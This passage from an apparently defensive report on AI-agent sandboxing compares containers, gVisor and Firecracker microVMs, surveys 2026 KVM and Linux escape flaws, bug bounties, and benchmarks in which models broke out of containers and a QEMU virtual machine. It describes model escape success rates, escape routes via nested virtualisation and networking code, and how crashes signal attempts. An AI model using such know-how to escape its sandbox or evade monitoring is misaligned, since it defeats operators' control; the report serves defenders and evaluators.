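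Firecracker's 2019 flaw was in a device that passes messages between guest and host. The developers had added the device not long before, and the flaw affected two releases. Two CVEs from 2020 only let someone slow or stall the monitor. An attacker who managed to run code in Firecracker through the 2019 flaw would still have been in the jail. By the gVisor developers' definition, that wouldn't count as an escape, and neither would VENOM unless the attacker also got out of the QEMU process.

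The entries for 2026 look quite different, because all of them are in the host kernel.

#### KVM in 2026

The first flaw, ITScape, affects KVM on 64-bit Arm processors and lets a guest run commands with the host kernel's privileges, according to VPNCentral's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability*, which also reports that an exploit is public. *Арендовал виртуалку* (Antipov, 2026) reported in June that the flaw had gone unnoticed for two years.

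Januscape followed in early July. *ALSA-2026:36957* (2026), a security notice from the Linux distribution AlmaLinux, lists it as a use-after-free, the same kind of memory error as GhostLock. It is in KVM's shadow paging code, which combined the two sets of tables in software before processors could translate addresses twice. The same update fixes a closely related error in that code, CVE-2026-46113. AlmaLinux had patched kernels ready for all three of its supported releases within days, according to Lukoshko's *Januscape and Bad Epoll* (2026).

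Current processors have made shadow paging mostly unnecessary, but KVM still uses it for nested virtualisation, in which a guest runs virtual machines of its own. Zapscape is in the same part of KVM and becomes reachable when an operator allows nested virtualisation for untrusted guests, according to GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM flaw could let privileged L1 guest code escape*. Zapscape's public demonstration creates an administrator-owned file on the host. Januscape probably depends on nested virtualisation too, at least on recent hardware. Linux has enabled the feature by default since late 2018, so an operator who doesn't need it has to turn it off.

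Some operators need nested virtualization. Firecracker requires KVM, so a company that wants to run it inside ordinary rented virtual machines has to find a cloud provider that allows nesting. The provider's host then exposes the code that contained Januscape and Zapscape. Using whole physical servers avoids nesting but costs more.

KVM can also expose a machine to attack by programs running outside any guest. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* reports that some distributions, including Red Hat's, let every user open KVM's control file. On those systems, an ordinary program could use Januscape to gain full control of the machine.

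CVE-2026-53360 is the flaw in AMD's memory encryption support that made the top group in the Openwall triage. Alsawaf traces it to kernel version 6.10, released in July 2024. The judgment that it could lead to full control comes from a model's reading of the source code, and no public exploit confirms it. The flaw depends on SEV-SNP, an encryption feature meant to protect a guest from its host. An operator worried about an agent needs to protect the host from the guest, and turning on SEV-SNP adds code that the agent can attack.

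Januscape is the KVM memory error that the same triage set aside as already fixed. By then Google had paid for a working escape based on it.

#### Google's kvmCTF

Google opened kvmCTF in June 2024 as a counterpart to its kernelCTF programme. Contestants log in to a guest on a machine Google provides and try to attack the host kernel through KVM. Only zero-days in KVM itself qualify, not flaws in QEMU. Rewards start at \$10,000 for limited access to the host's memory and reach \$250,000 for a full escape.

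Google paid the full \$250,000 for Januscape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays \$250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Linux Pro Magazine reports that Kim, who found Januscape, says the winning entry used it. The magazine calls it the first guest-to-host exploit to work on both Intel and AMD processors. The public demonstration only crashes the host.

That is 2.7 times what Google paid for GhostLock, which allowed an escape from a container. Google sets both rewards, so the ratio reflects how much it wants to know about each kind of flaw and is only weak evidence of how hard each is to find. The programme had run for two years and offered a quarter of a million dollars, which is still better evidence than most that human researchers rarely find KVM escapes. However, there are no public totals for contestants or failed attempts, and Kim appears to have found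 ITScape as well. If one person can find two escapes in a few months, the others may be rare only because few people look for them.

### What fuzzing finds in hypervisors

Fuzzing a virtual machine monitor is hard because its devices read much of their input from the guest's memory. A device may follow an address in one structure to a second structure, which points to a third. Random bytes almost never form a valid chain, so a simple fuzzer tests little beyond the device's first check.

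V-SHUTTLE, a research fuzzer that Baviskar and colleagues describe, solves this by automatically splitting the nested structures and supplying each piece when the device requests it. It found 35 previously unknown flaws in QEMU and VirtualBox, 17 of which received CVEs. Many flaws of this kind only crash the monitor, so the 35 can't all be assumed to allow an escape. QEMU was well over a decade old by then and VENOM had already been disclosed, yet its devices still contained many mistakes that a better fuzzer could find.

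Firecracker's developers fuzz their code as well. They also check some of the code that interprets the guest's requests with Kani, a tool that determines whether any possible input can make Rust code break a stated rule. This is feasible because there is so little of that code, and it would be impossible for 1.4 million lines of C.

Neither fuzzing nor proof helps much with the host kernel beneath the virtual machine monitor. Syzkaller can generate packets and run small guests under KVM, but it missed the 2026 flaws. A proof about Firecracker doesn't cover what Linux does with a packet after Firecracker correctly passes it on.

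### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs model-written code in a product called Vercel Sandbox. In August 2026 it invited the public to try to break out of it. According to Vercel (2026), each customer's code runs in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, on a physical server rented from Amazon. A firewall on the host, out of the guest's reach, controls which internet addresses the code can contact. Vercel treats only the microVM and the firewall as security boundaries. It assumes that the code inside is hostile and already has full control of the guest kernel.

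This is close to what AI control assumes, and Vercel had agents in mind. Before the challenge, its chief technology officer had an open-weight model without safeguards attack the sandbox. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer.

The challenge ran for two weeks, from August 18 to September 1, with up to \$1 million available in total. Vercel paid by severity:

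| Severity | Smallest reward | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | \$1,000 | \$5,000 |
| Medium | \$5,000 | \$10,000 |
| High | \$10,000 | \$25,000 |
| Critical | \$25,000 | \$50,000 |

Vercel offered contestants rewards for escaping to the host, reading or crashing another customer's sandbox, or defeating the firewall. Escapes from the container to the guest kernel earned nothing. Contestants had to demonstrate each flaw on a running sandbox, not just find it by reading code.

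Yibelo reports in *PwnEscape* that Vercel's final tally had a single Critical finding. Yibelo's team at the security company pwn.ai found that flaw within three days of the announcement and also reported a separate way around the network restrictions. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that another company later described a flaw in the product's network filter.

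One Critical finding in two weeks is a good result for Vercel, but the contest was a limited test. The top reward was a fifth of what Google pays for a full KVM escape, so a researcher who already had one would have earned more by taking it to Google. Two weeks is also a short time for this kind of work, at least for people working by hand.

#### Where the flaw was

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed the finding on October 3 and called it a KVM zero-day, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Firerun also relays a report that the team received \$50,000. Details released on October 15 showed that the flaw was in the host kernel's ordinary code for internet traffic, not in KVM or Firecracker. That code checked a packet and later relied on information from the guest that could make the check invalid.

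Yibelo says that the team found no misconfiguration in the sandbox and that it was better protected than the industry norm. The jailer and Firecracker's 24-call filter made no difference, because the guest only had to send packets, which any sandbox with a network connection can do.

Yibelo told The Hacker News that the team used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning, while people directed the work and tested the model's ideas on real kernels (*Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol is the weaker of the two models that OpenAI used to search the kernel.

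#### Live systems and the laboratory

Yibelo's team demonstrated three results, but only one of them on Vercel's live service.

| Result | Where the team showed it |
|---|---|
| Reading the host's memory | Vercel's live sandboxes, confirmed by Vercel |
| Crashing the host and every sandbox on it | The team's own machines |
| Running code with full control of the host | The team's own machines |

The team had set up its machines to match Vercel's, so the last two results would probably have carried over there. Yibelo was careful not to claim that they had. Testing them on a live service would have risked other customers' work.

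The memory leak is serious by itself because a host's memory can contain passwords, keys and other customers' data. Each packet leaked only about 32 bytes, but the guest could send any number of packets. Leaking a megabyte would take around 31,000 packets, which an ordinary network connection can carry in seconds. Vercel said none of the reports it received showed access to customers' own data, and The Hacker News found no sign of real attacks by mid-October.

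#### After the disclosure

Vercel privately warned other affected providers before the details came out, according to Yibelo, but everyone else had to wait. Blanco (2026) reports in *PwnEscape* that the fix reached the main kernel on October 14, about eight weeks after the discovery and one day before publication. On October 16, AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) announced fixed kernels for testing. Guyot (2026) reports in *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* that by October 19, Debian had issued fixes and hosting companies had begun restarting their servers.

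The fix adds a check in five places in the networking code. Its author, a Red Hat engineer, calls it "a defence in depth measure" and points to a fuller check at the stage where packets enter the kernel. The researchers warn that similar mistakes may exist elsewhere in that code. An agent could use the published fix as a guide when looking for them.

The kernel project scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and Red Hat scored it 8.8, but Ubuntu rated it "Medium". A company that patches in order of Ubuntu's ratings could have left the flaw open for weeks while its description was public.

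AlmaLinux found that all three of its supported releases were affected. The oldest uses a kernel based on a 2018 version, so the flaw could well be at least eight years old, although Red Hat, whose code AlmaLinux follows, may have added the faulty part later.

In November, pwn.ai demonstrated an attack against Firecracker. OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reports on November 8 that pwn.ai used PwnEscape to leave the virtual machine and run code on the host with full control. OpenNET names no live service as the target. Headlines such as iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describe the effect correctly, but the flaw was in Linux, and a host with the October fix should be safe from this attack.

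### A small monitor on a large kernel

The case for microVMs is stronger than the list of five 2026 flaws suggests. An operator running Firecracker on Intel or AMD servers can turn off nested virtualisation, which blocks Zapscape and probably Januscape. ITScape affects only Arm, and CVE-2026-53360 needs SEV-SNP, which a sandbox for agents has little use for. That probably leaves only PwnEscape. The same operator using containers would have been exposed to Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, GhostLock and any of OpenAI's 948 flaws that work from inside a container.

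The best argument on the other side is that nobody has searched for flaws reachable from inside a guest as hard as OpenAI searched for flaws reachable by an ordinary user. OpenAI's agents started with a login on the kernel they attacked, while the 2026 escapes came from a few researchers and one two-week contest. If exploitable flaws fell in proportion to Unikraft's count of code, a 160-fold reduction would leave about six of the 948. Researchers have already disclosed five in a single year with much less effort, although most of those need particular hardware or settings. A search on OpenAI's scale would probably find more than six across all configurations. It might find only one or two that work against a single, carefully chosen configuration, but one is enough for an agent to escape.

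After PwnEscape, an operator should also count the host's networking code as exposed. Kernel developers keep finding serious flaws in that code. Before October, a reasonable list of exposed components had only KVM and the monitor on it, and Unikraft's July guide listed KVM alone. Firecracker emulates a network card only if the operator configures one, so an agent that works entirely on local files can run without one and could not have used PwnEscape. Most coding agents need to download packages. An operator could fetch these in advance, or pass them in through a small program on the host, but would then have to secure that program too.

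## How do the three compare when measured side by side?

In the best side-by-side measurements, a container without a system call filter exposed far more of the host than gVisor or a microVM did. Andronchik and Lokhmakov made these measurements in May 2026, comparing five sandbox products on one machine. Their results don't settle whether gVisor or Firecracker exposes less, and the two didn't test a container with a normal seccomp filter. In the 39 papers that Rashidi reviewed, researchers almost never tested isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark.

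### Five products on one machine

Three of the five products run microVMs, each with a different virtual machine monitor. E2B uses Firecracker, arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor, and microsandbox uses a small library called libkrun. The other two are gVisor and Daytona, and Daytona runs ordinary containers through runc.

The test machine was a rented physical server with Ubuntu 24.04 and version 6.8 of the Linux kernel. The researchers created every sandbox with the product's default settings, so the results describe what a customer gets without changing anything. They compared six things:

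- how much of the host the sandbox exposes;
- what the code inside can learn about the host;
- which extra Linux protections are on, and which an operator could add;
- published vulnerabilities;
- how quickly fixes reach users;
- how much public fuzzing the software gets.

The first three rely mostly on live sandboxes and the rest on public records. The researchers ran no exploits and chose not to combine the results into one score.

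Their threat model comes from the UK AI Security Institute's guidance on sandboxing. In it, a single operator runs hostile code on its own hardware, with no outgoing network access. It excludes attacks on other customers, side channels, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and the use of unpublished flaws. Two of these limits matter a good deal for AI control. Most coding agents need a network connection, which is all PwnEscape required, and operators should worry most about an agent that finds unpublished flaws itself.

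### What each sandbox exposed

The researchers ran two harmless tasks 100 times each in every sandbox. The light one printed a line of text, and the heavy one loaded Python's data-analysis libraries. They recorded which system calls reached the host kernel, then read the filter on the process that made those calls. Finally, they checked from inside each sandbox whether 14 risky kernel features were reachable.

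| Product | Technology | Different host calls observed (light / heavy) | Calls the filter allows | Risky features reachable, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 33 / 41 | 84 | 5 |
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | 13 / 13 | 55 | 7 |
| microsandbox | libkrun microVM | 22 / 25 | No filter | 11 |
| Daytona | Container | 57 / 62 | No filter | 11 |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor microVM | 5 / 8 | Filter present, length unknown | 12 |

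An attacker can make any call the filter allows, including calls that a harmless task doesn't need, so the observed calls are only a lower bound. In Daytona the agent can make host calls from the start, while in the other products it first has to take over the monitor or gVisor's Sentry. The 55 calls for E2B are more than twice the 24 that Firecracker's developers reported in 2020.

The low figures for arrakis may make it look safer than it is. Its monitor had worker threads for io_uring, so it may have batched many disk operations into very few system calls. The host kernel still does the work of those operations, and it does so through io_uring, one of its most heavily attacked features.

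### Why a microVM came last

The 14 features are nine system calls, three device files, and two files that change kernel settings. The researchers chose each because attackers had used it, or something like it, in known kernel exploits or container escapes. On this measure, arrakis did worse than Daytona, which has no second kernel.

This is mostly because of where the researchers measured. The test program ran inside the sandbox, so its requests went to whichever kernel serves the agent there. In Daytona that is the host kernel, and all 11 features are host code that an agent can attack directly. In gVisor it is the Sentry, and in a microVM it is the guest's own kernel.

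If the flaws were counted on the host, the scores would be about 11 for Daytona, one for arrakis and zero for the other three. Those zeros wouldn't show that the host is safe either, because the list draws mainly on flaws that ordinary programs and containers can reach, and it leaves out the host's networking code, where PwnEscape was.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't consistently distinguish the guest kernel's attack surface from the host's. They credit E2B's score of seven to Firecracker's tight filter, but that filter restricts Firecracker's own calls to the host and doesn't affect what a program can call in the guest kernel. A likelier reason is that arrakis and microsandbox run the agent's code as an administrator and E2B apparently doesn't. They also mistakenly treat device files in a microVM as a direct route to the host's drivers, when those files belong to the guest kernel.

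The only feature that matters on arrakis is KVM's control file, which a program in the guest can open. The researchers sent it three read-only queries, without creating a virtual machine, and the answers showed a working copy of KVM that could run further virtual machines with up to six processors each. This capability, called nested virtualisation, exposes the host to Zapscape and probably Januscape. The warning for arrakis was therefore justified, although the score of 12 greatly exaggerates the problem. The operator has to turn nesting off from the host, because an agent that controls the guest kernel can use the processor's virtualisation features even if the control file is deleted from the guest.

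#### Products and technologies

MicroVMs do not require nested virtualisation; one product enabled it by default. The three microVM products differ in other ways that matter more than the 14-feature score.

Firecracker's filter covers all five of its threads in E2B. In arrakis, the filter covers 32 of the monitor's 33 threads, and checking only the main thread would have missed the gap. The gap could matter because threads in one process share memory, so an attacker who controls one may be able to influence another. Microsandbox has no filter on any of its 16 threads. It therefore lacks the second barrier that makes Firecracker's design attractive, and an agent that took over its monitor could make any system call to the host kernel.

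All three monitors also ran with the host administrator's full powers. This is surprising for E2B, because Firecracker's jailer is designed partly to remove those powers. An operator could remove them, and add most of the other restrictions the researchers looked for, by changing how the monitor starts. But the researchers inferred this from the products' source code and didn't test whether the sandboxes would still run with these changes.

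An operator who buys a "Firecracker sandbox" may therefore get less than Firecracker's documentation describes. The companies that package these products also determine most of the delay before a fix arrives, which ranged from zero to at least 471 days.

#### The missing seccomp test

Because Daytona runs its containers without Docker's default filter, the study has no result for seccomp as most people use it.

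Its data allow a rough estimate for an ordinary Docker container. The only features Daytona couldn't reach were the three device files, so all nine risky system calls were open to it. Docker's default filter blocks at least four of those calls: the ones for io_uring, user namespaces, performance tracing and the key store. An ordinary Docker container would therefore reach at most seven features. E2B also scored seven, but the container's would all be in the host kernel.

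### What the agent can learn about its host

An agent that knows which kernel and hardware it faces can look up flaws in them and prepare an exploit before trying anything. The researchers ran 28 checks for this kind of information in each sandbox.

| Product | Leaks | What leaked |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 0 | Nothing |
| microsandbox | 0 | Nothing |
| arrakis | 1 | Processor model |
| gVisor | 2 | Total memory and the machine's product name |
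| Daytona | 10 | Kernel version, processor details, disk serial numbers and more |

The kernel version is the most useful item for an attacker, since it narrows down which published flaws the host still has. Daytona also revealed the processor's microcode version, which helps show whether the host has fixes for side channels such as Spectre. The disk serial numbers would let an agent recognise the same machine in a later session.

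The leaks in arrakis and gVisor are minor. An operator can stop the arrakis leak by changing a setting, and the gVisor leaks come from files that its developers haven't fully imitated yet. Hiding the host's details also does little against an exploit that works on many versions.

### Comparing the vulnerability records

The study counts CVEs over the two years to May 20, 2026, and surveys the fuzzing that outsiders can see.

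| Software | CVEs | Escapes, as the study classifies them | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | 4 | 4 | Two small targets on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for open-source projects |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuous, with public results |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 18 targets, which the project compiles but doesn't run |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |

Over the same period the Linux kernel received about 3,500 CVEs, but the kernel project assigns them far more freely than gVisor does.

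Runc's record is the clearest. All four of its CVEs are escapes, as are 13 of the 16 it has ever had, and most of the recent ones involve the same delicate task of setting up a container's files. OSV's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, records another runc flaw published on July 1, after the count closed. The flaw is in how runc follows symbolic links. Version 1.3.6 fixes it, but the Docker release in the study came with 1.3.5.

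#### Firecracker's two "escapes"

The study treats Firecracker's two 2026 flaws as a break with its clean history, but an agent could use neither to escape a default installation.

The first is a memory error in an optional way of connecting the guest's devices. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a guest administrator could use it to crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host. Running code also requires conditions such as a custom guest kernel, and the option is off by default. Anthropic reported the flaw, and AWS announced the fix in April. An agent with full control of its guest might be able to meet some of those conditions, so operators have a good reason to leave the option off.

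The second flaw is in the jailer. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes it as letting a user overwrite files on the host, and AWS fixed it in January. Debian's *CVE-2026-1386* specifies that the attacker must be a user on the host who can already write to the jailer's folders. Code inside the guest doesn't have that access.

This changes one of the study's main verdicts, that only gVisor resists escape without caveats. To earn that rating, a product must have had no escape CVEs in the two years and have either continuous fuzzing or a tight filter. Without these two flaws, E2B would earn it too, unless it turns on the optional device connection. The study doesn't report whether it does.

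#### Cloud Hypervisor's flaw

Cloud Hypervisor's escape flaw is more serious. NVD's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a use-after-free in the monitor's emulated disk that a guest can trigger. The flaw was in every version from 21.0 until the fix in 51.2. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that it affects the default configuration and that the project's advisory warns of a full escape to the host.

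The study ranks Cloud Hypervisor first on vulnerability history because it has two CVEs and gVisor has three. But none of gVisor's three gives an attacker any control outside the sandbox, so an operator should read the individual entries and ignore the ranking.

The counts also leave out KVM, which all the microVM products depend on, so Januscape, which Ars Technica reported in July, wouldn't have added to any microVM product's total.

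### When no published flaws means no one has looked

Libkrun has no CVEs, but the study leaves it out of the ranking because this may only mean that people haven't looked for flaws. Libkrun has about 72,000 lines of code, close to Firecracker's 85,000, but only about 2,100 GitHub stars, compared with Firecracker's 34,200. The researchers found no public fuzzer or academic study for libkrun. Its developers could also have fixed flaws without requesting CVEs.

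A small calculation shows how much the searching matters. Suppose a monitor contains 20 serious flaws, and the people looking have a 2% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find none is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

If heavier scrutiny raised the chance of finding each flaw to 30%, the chance of finding none would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Zero CVEs would be impressive for software that skilled people had attacked for years, but we would expect zero for libkrun whether its code is good or bad.

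Fuzzing helps show how hard people have looked for flaws, but only if the fuzzer runs. One of Cloud Hypervisor's 18 fuzzing targets covers the imitated disk that contained the 2026 flaw, but the project's automatic checks only compiled this target and never ran it. Someone from the Qubes OS project, which builds a security-focused operating system, found the flaw in a manual audit. Running the fuzzer might have caught it sooner, though the flaw depends partly on timing, which fuzzers handle badly. Cloud Hypervisor's other recent CVE came from an internal review.

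The entry for Firecracker also needs care, because nobody outside the company can check how often its developers fuzz it or how much code those tests reach. The only fuzzing support in the public code is a build option that makes outside fuzzing easier. gVisor's fuzzing results are public, which gives outsiders a better reason to trust its code. No product in the study combines a microVM with continuous public fuzzing.

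### From exposure to risk

The measurements are enough to rank Daytona last, because its agents can use the host kernel directly, with no filter, and can see its version. Microsandbox and arrakis come next. Both have a second kernel, but one lacks a filter and the other has nested virtualisation. E2B and gVisor expose the least. Firecracker's filter allows fewer calls than the Sentry's, but Firecracker also needs the host to run KVM and process the guest's packets, and the study has no count that compares these on the same scale.

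The size of the gaps is much less certain. Firecracker's 55 system calls are about a sixth of the roughly 340 that Linux offers, but they don't necessarily expose a sixth of the kernel's flaws. A monitor runs its guest through ioctl, so one of the 55 calls gives access to all of KVM.

To estimate the probability of escape from exposure, an operator would need to know how many exploitable flaws the exposed code contains and how likely a given model is to find and use one in the time it has. The study measures neither, and the second can only be measured by letting capable models attack sandboxes and counting how often they escape.

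## How do capable models do against these barriers?

Several groups have told models to break out of a sandbox and counted how often they succeeded. In the first half of 2026, the best model tested could escape from a container that had any one of 18 known weaknesses. In August, another model broke out of an ordinary QEMU virtual machine using flaws that nobody had reported. The same model failed against Firecracker, although the host very likely had a flaw that would have let it out. There is no comparable published result for gVisor.

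### Eighteen planted weaknesses

The UK's AI Security Institute makes software for testing agents inside sandboxes, and it saw a risk that more capable agents would find flaws in those sandboxes. It built SandboxEscapeBench with the University of Oxford to measure that risk. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes the benchmark's 18 tasks. In each task, a model runs in a container with one deliberate weakness and has to read a file on the host.

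Four of the weaknesses are in Kubernetes, eight are in the container's settings or runtime, and six are in the kernel. Some are simple mistakes, such as starting the container in privileged mode. Others are flaws in runc or Linux that take several steps to exploit. All are publicly known and have working exploits.

The "host" in each task is a virtual machine with nothing valuable on it. A model that escapes the container is still inside this second sandbox, so the researchers can run the test without endangering their own systems.

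The models had a command line, a network connection and, in most tasks, administrator powers inside the container. They were told they were in a container and had to get out, but not which weakness it had. Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist in container escapes would need, and two other experts largely agreed. At levels 1 and 2, which should take a specialist less than half an hour, the large models usually escaped. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of attempts. Neither escaped at level 4 or 5. Across all levels, GPT-5 succeeded 50% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 18% and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B 16%. The paper gives Opus 4.5's overall rate as 49% in one place and 56% in another.

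The models also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't planned. Two used default login details left on the outer virtual machine, and another used a flaw in a kernel that the researchers had set up to test a different flaw. The researchers closed these routes. But they specialise in sandboxing agents and still missed these openings while building a test of sandbox escape, so an ordinary operator has probably left a few as well.

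#### Hints and extra computation

In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models which weakness the container had. Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5's barely changed with a full token budget. So for Opus 4.5, much of the difficulty was finding the weakness. This makes it more useful to hide the kernel version from the agent, as E2B does and Daytona doesn't.

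Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each tenfold increase in the limit added about the same number of percentage points. Limiting an agent's computation therefore gives an operator some protection, but there is no obvious limit below which the agent is safe.

Marchand and colleagues warn that this is an average over many weaknesses. A model may make no progress on a particular weakness until it has used a lot of computation, so a few short, failed attempts are weak evidence that a container is secure. Many attempts cost around \$1, so it is cheap to keep trying.

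### From half the attempts to every task

The researchers had to update the benchmark within two months of publishing it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, less than five months after Opus 4.5 came out. Mythos Preview escaped at least once on each of the 18 tasks, including those at levels 4 and 5.

The improvement looks larger than it was, for two reasons. The researchers gave the newer models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit. And solving a task at least once in five attempts is easier than solving it every time. The table gives a fairer comparison because it uses the number of failed attempts the paper reports for each model. The last column assumes each model made the planned 90 attempts.

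| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 (100%) | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 (65%) | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 (63%) | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 (47%) | 64% |

Mythos Preview's 84% is still well above Opus 4.5's rate of about 50%. The larger budget can't explain the whole gain, because Opus 4.6 had the same budget and reached only about 66%.

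#### What a crash tells a defender

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, its own attack made either the container or the outer virtual machine stop responding, so it couldn't run any more commands. Across the four models, the median crash came 11% of the way through the attempt. These crashes hadn't appeared in the original tests, probably because weaker models with smaller budgets rarely got as far as the complicated attacks that cause them.

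A kernel crash on a real container host takes down every container on the machine, which the operator is unlikely to miss. It also ends the attempt, so Marchand and colleagues count it as a failure for the attacker.

But this only helps if someone responds. Many systems restart a crashed sandbox automatically, which would give the agent another try. If Mythos Preview's attempts were independent, two tries would give it about a 97% chance of escaping, up from 84% with one. Stopping the agent after the first crash and finding out what caused it would prevent a second try.

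Even then, only about one attempt in six would have triggered the warning, and the other five would have ended in an escape. Crashes are a better warning when the attacker is using an unfamiliar flaw and has to experiment. An agent with a well-tested exploit, like the one for GhostLock that worked 97% of the time, would seldom trigger it.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench can be escaped using a published method. Some of the exploits date to 2014, so they may well be in the models' training data. A high score shows that a model can recognise and exploit known weaknesses, but not that it could escape from a fully patched and properly configured container. OpenAI's discovery of 948 kernel flaws suggests that such a container may have exploitable flaws too.

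The benchmark also has no monitoring, and the models had no reason to be stealthy. Real monitoring would stop some of these attempts, but it would have to work quickly, because most successful attempts took fewer than 25 messages. A person who reviewed transcripts at the end of the day would be too late to prevent these escapes.

In other ways the test was harder than real life. The agents were simple, with no web search and no memory between attempts. An agent with those tools might do better.

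The tasks don't include escapes from virtual machines, so the scores can't be used to compare the barriers. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* does report that the company ran all the scenarios against its own isolation product and had no escapes when the product was properly configured. One would expect this of any design with a separate kernel, including gVisor and microVMs, and it doesn't show whether a model could find a flaw in Edera's own code. Proper configuration also matters because some of the Kubernetes tasks depend on permissions that an operator has granted by mistake.

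### Breaking out of an ordinary virtual machine

In August 2026, the security consultancy Trail of Bits tried a harder target. It had early access from OpenAI to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model version for security work. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes asking the model to escape from a QEMU virtual machine running under KVM on a Linux workstation. Dinaburg counts three escapes, and he strengthened the machine after each of the first two.

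| State of the host | What the model used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks behind on kernel updates | Januscape, a known flaw with a fix available | The host locked up |
| All of the distribution's updates installed | A known flaw, plus a bug that developers had fixed without giving it a CVE; the distribution had shipped neither fix | Escape |
| QEMU and its network library rebuilt from the latest source | Three zero-days, plus a kernel bug whose fix the distribution hadn't picked up | Escape |

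The first result is a near miss. No working exploit for Januscape was public, so the model wrote its own, which froze the whole machine about an hour after the model started. Dinaburg believes the exploit would have worked after some revision, which is plausible, but the model did not escape.

The other two results are more worrying because a careful administrator could easily have been in the same position. The second machine had every update offered by its distribution, Debian 12, an older release that still receives security fixes. But some fixes had not reached Debian 12, and the developers of one component had fixed a bug without marking it as a security problem. An administrator who only watched for CVEs would have missed that fix, but the model found it.

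For the third attempt, Dinaburg also removed the QEMU features that the virtual machine didn't need. This attack surface reduction didn't stop the model, but it may have slowed it down, since the model used one flaw in the first attempt, two in the second and four in the third. Dinaburg changed the patches and the features together, though, so we can't tell how much the smaller QEMU contributed.

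The model could work on its own for about 12 hours, abandoning approaches that failed and returning to earlier ideas. Dinaburg's main contribution was to restart the computer whenever the model froze it.

#### Conditions that helped the model

The model started on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there. Dinaburg chose this setup because a failed attack could crash the virtual machine and destroy the model's work. The setup could have allowed the model to cheat. It also meant that a crash didn't end the attempt, whereas in SandboxEscapeBench it does. An agent confined to the sandbox would have lost its work, and probably alerted its operator, the first time it froze the host.

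The host's protections against processor side channels were also off, which is unusual outside a developer's own machine. The model detected this and tried to exploit it, but the results were too unreliable to use, so the missing protections probably made little difference.

One ordinary barrier, AppArmor, did work. The model found a known flaw in the host's printing service, for which Debian 12 had no fix, but AppArmor prevented it from completing the attack. AppArmor limits what a program may do even after an attacker has taken it over, so it didn't need a rule for this specific flaw.

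These conditions make the test a poor estimate of how often an agent would escape in practice, but they don't account for the zero-days. A model found three new flaws in heavily studied software and combined them into a working escape within hours, and a stronger model came out later in the year.

### Firecracker and the stronger targets

Dinaburg also tried Firecracker, which was the only environment the model failed to escape, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec (*VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*). Dinaburg reports that the model did freeze the host, which suggests the host had at least one flaw that the model could trigger but not control.

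This fits the earlier evidence for small monitors, because Firecracker has neither the devices nor the network library that the model attacked in QEMU. But PwnEscape, the flaw in Linux's networking code, was still unfixed that August, and Debian and other distributions later had to patch it. If Dinaburg's Firecracker machine had a network connection, it very likely had a way out that the model didn't find.

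Yibelo's team found PwnEscape in the same month with GPT-5.6 Sol, human direction and Omega-Pwn, its experimental system for running security research with models. The two results came from closely related models, so the difference was probably due to the effort and tools around the model rather than what the model could understand. An operator shouldn't treat one failed attempt, even by a very capable model, as evidence that a microVM has no exploitable flaws.

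Vercel's chief technology officer made the other public attempt on a microVM, using an open-weight model that also failed to escape. In total, models working mostly alone have failed twice, and a model working with experts has succeeded once. All three attempts used models from before the GPT-6 generation.

Newer models have been tested on different targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, gives GPT-6 Astra a 100% average success rate on individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and the score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. If that holds in real systems, models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding it, which makes monitoring more valuable.

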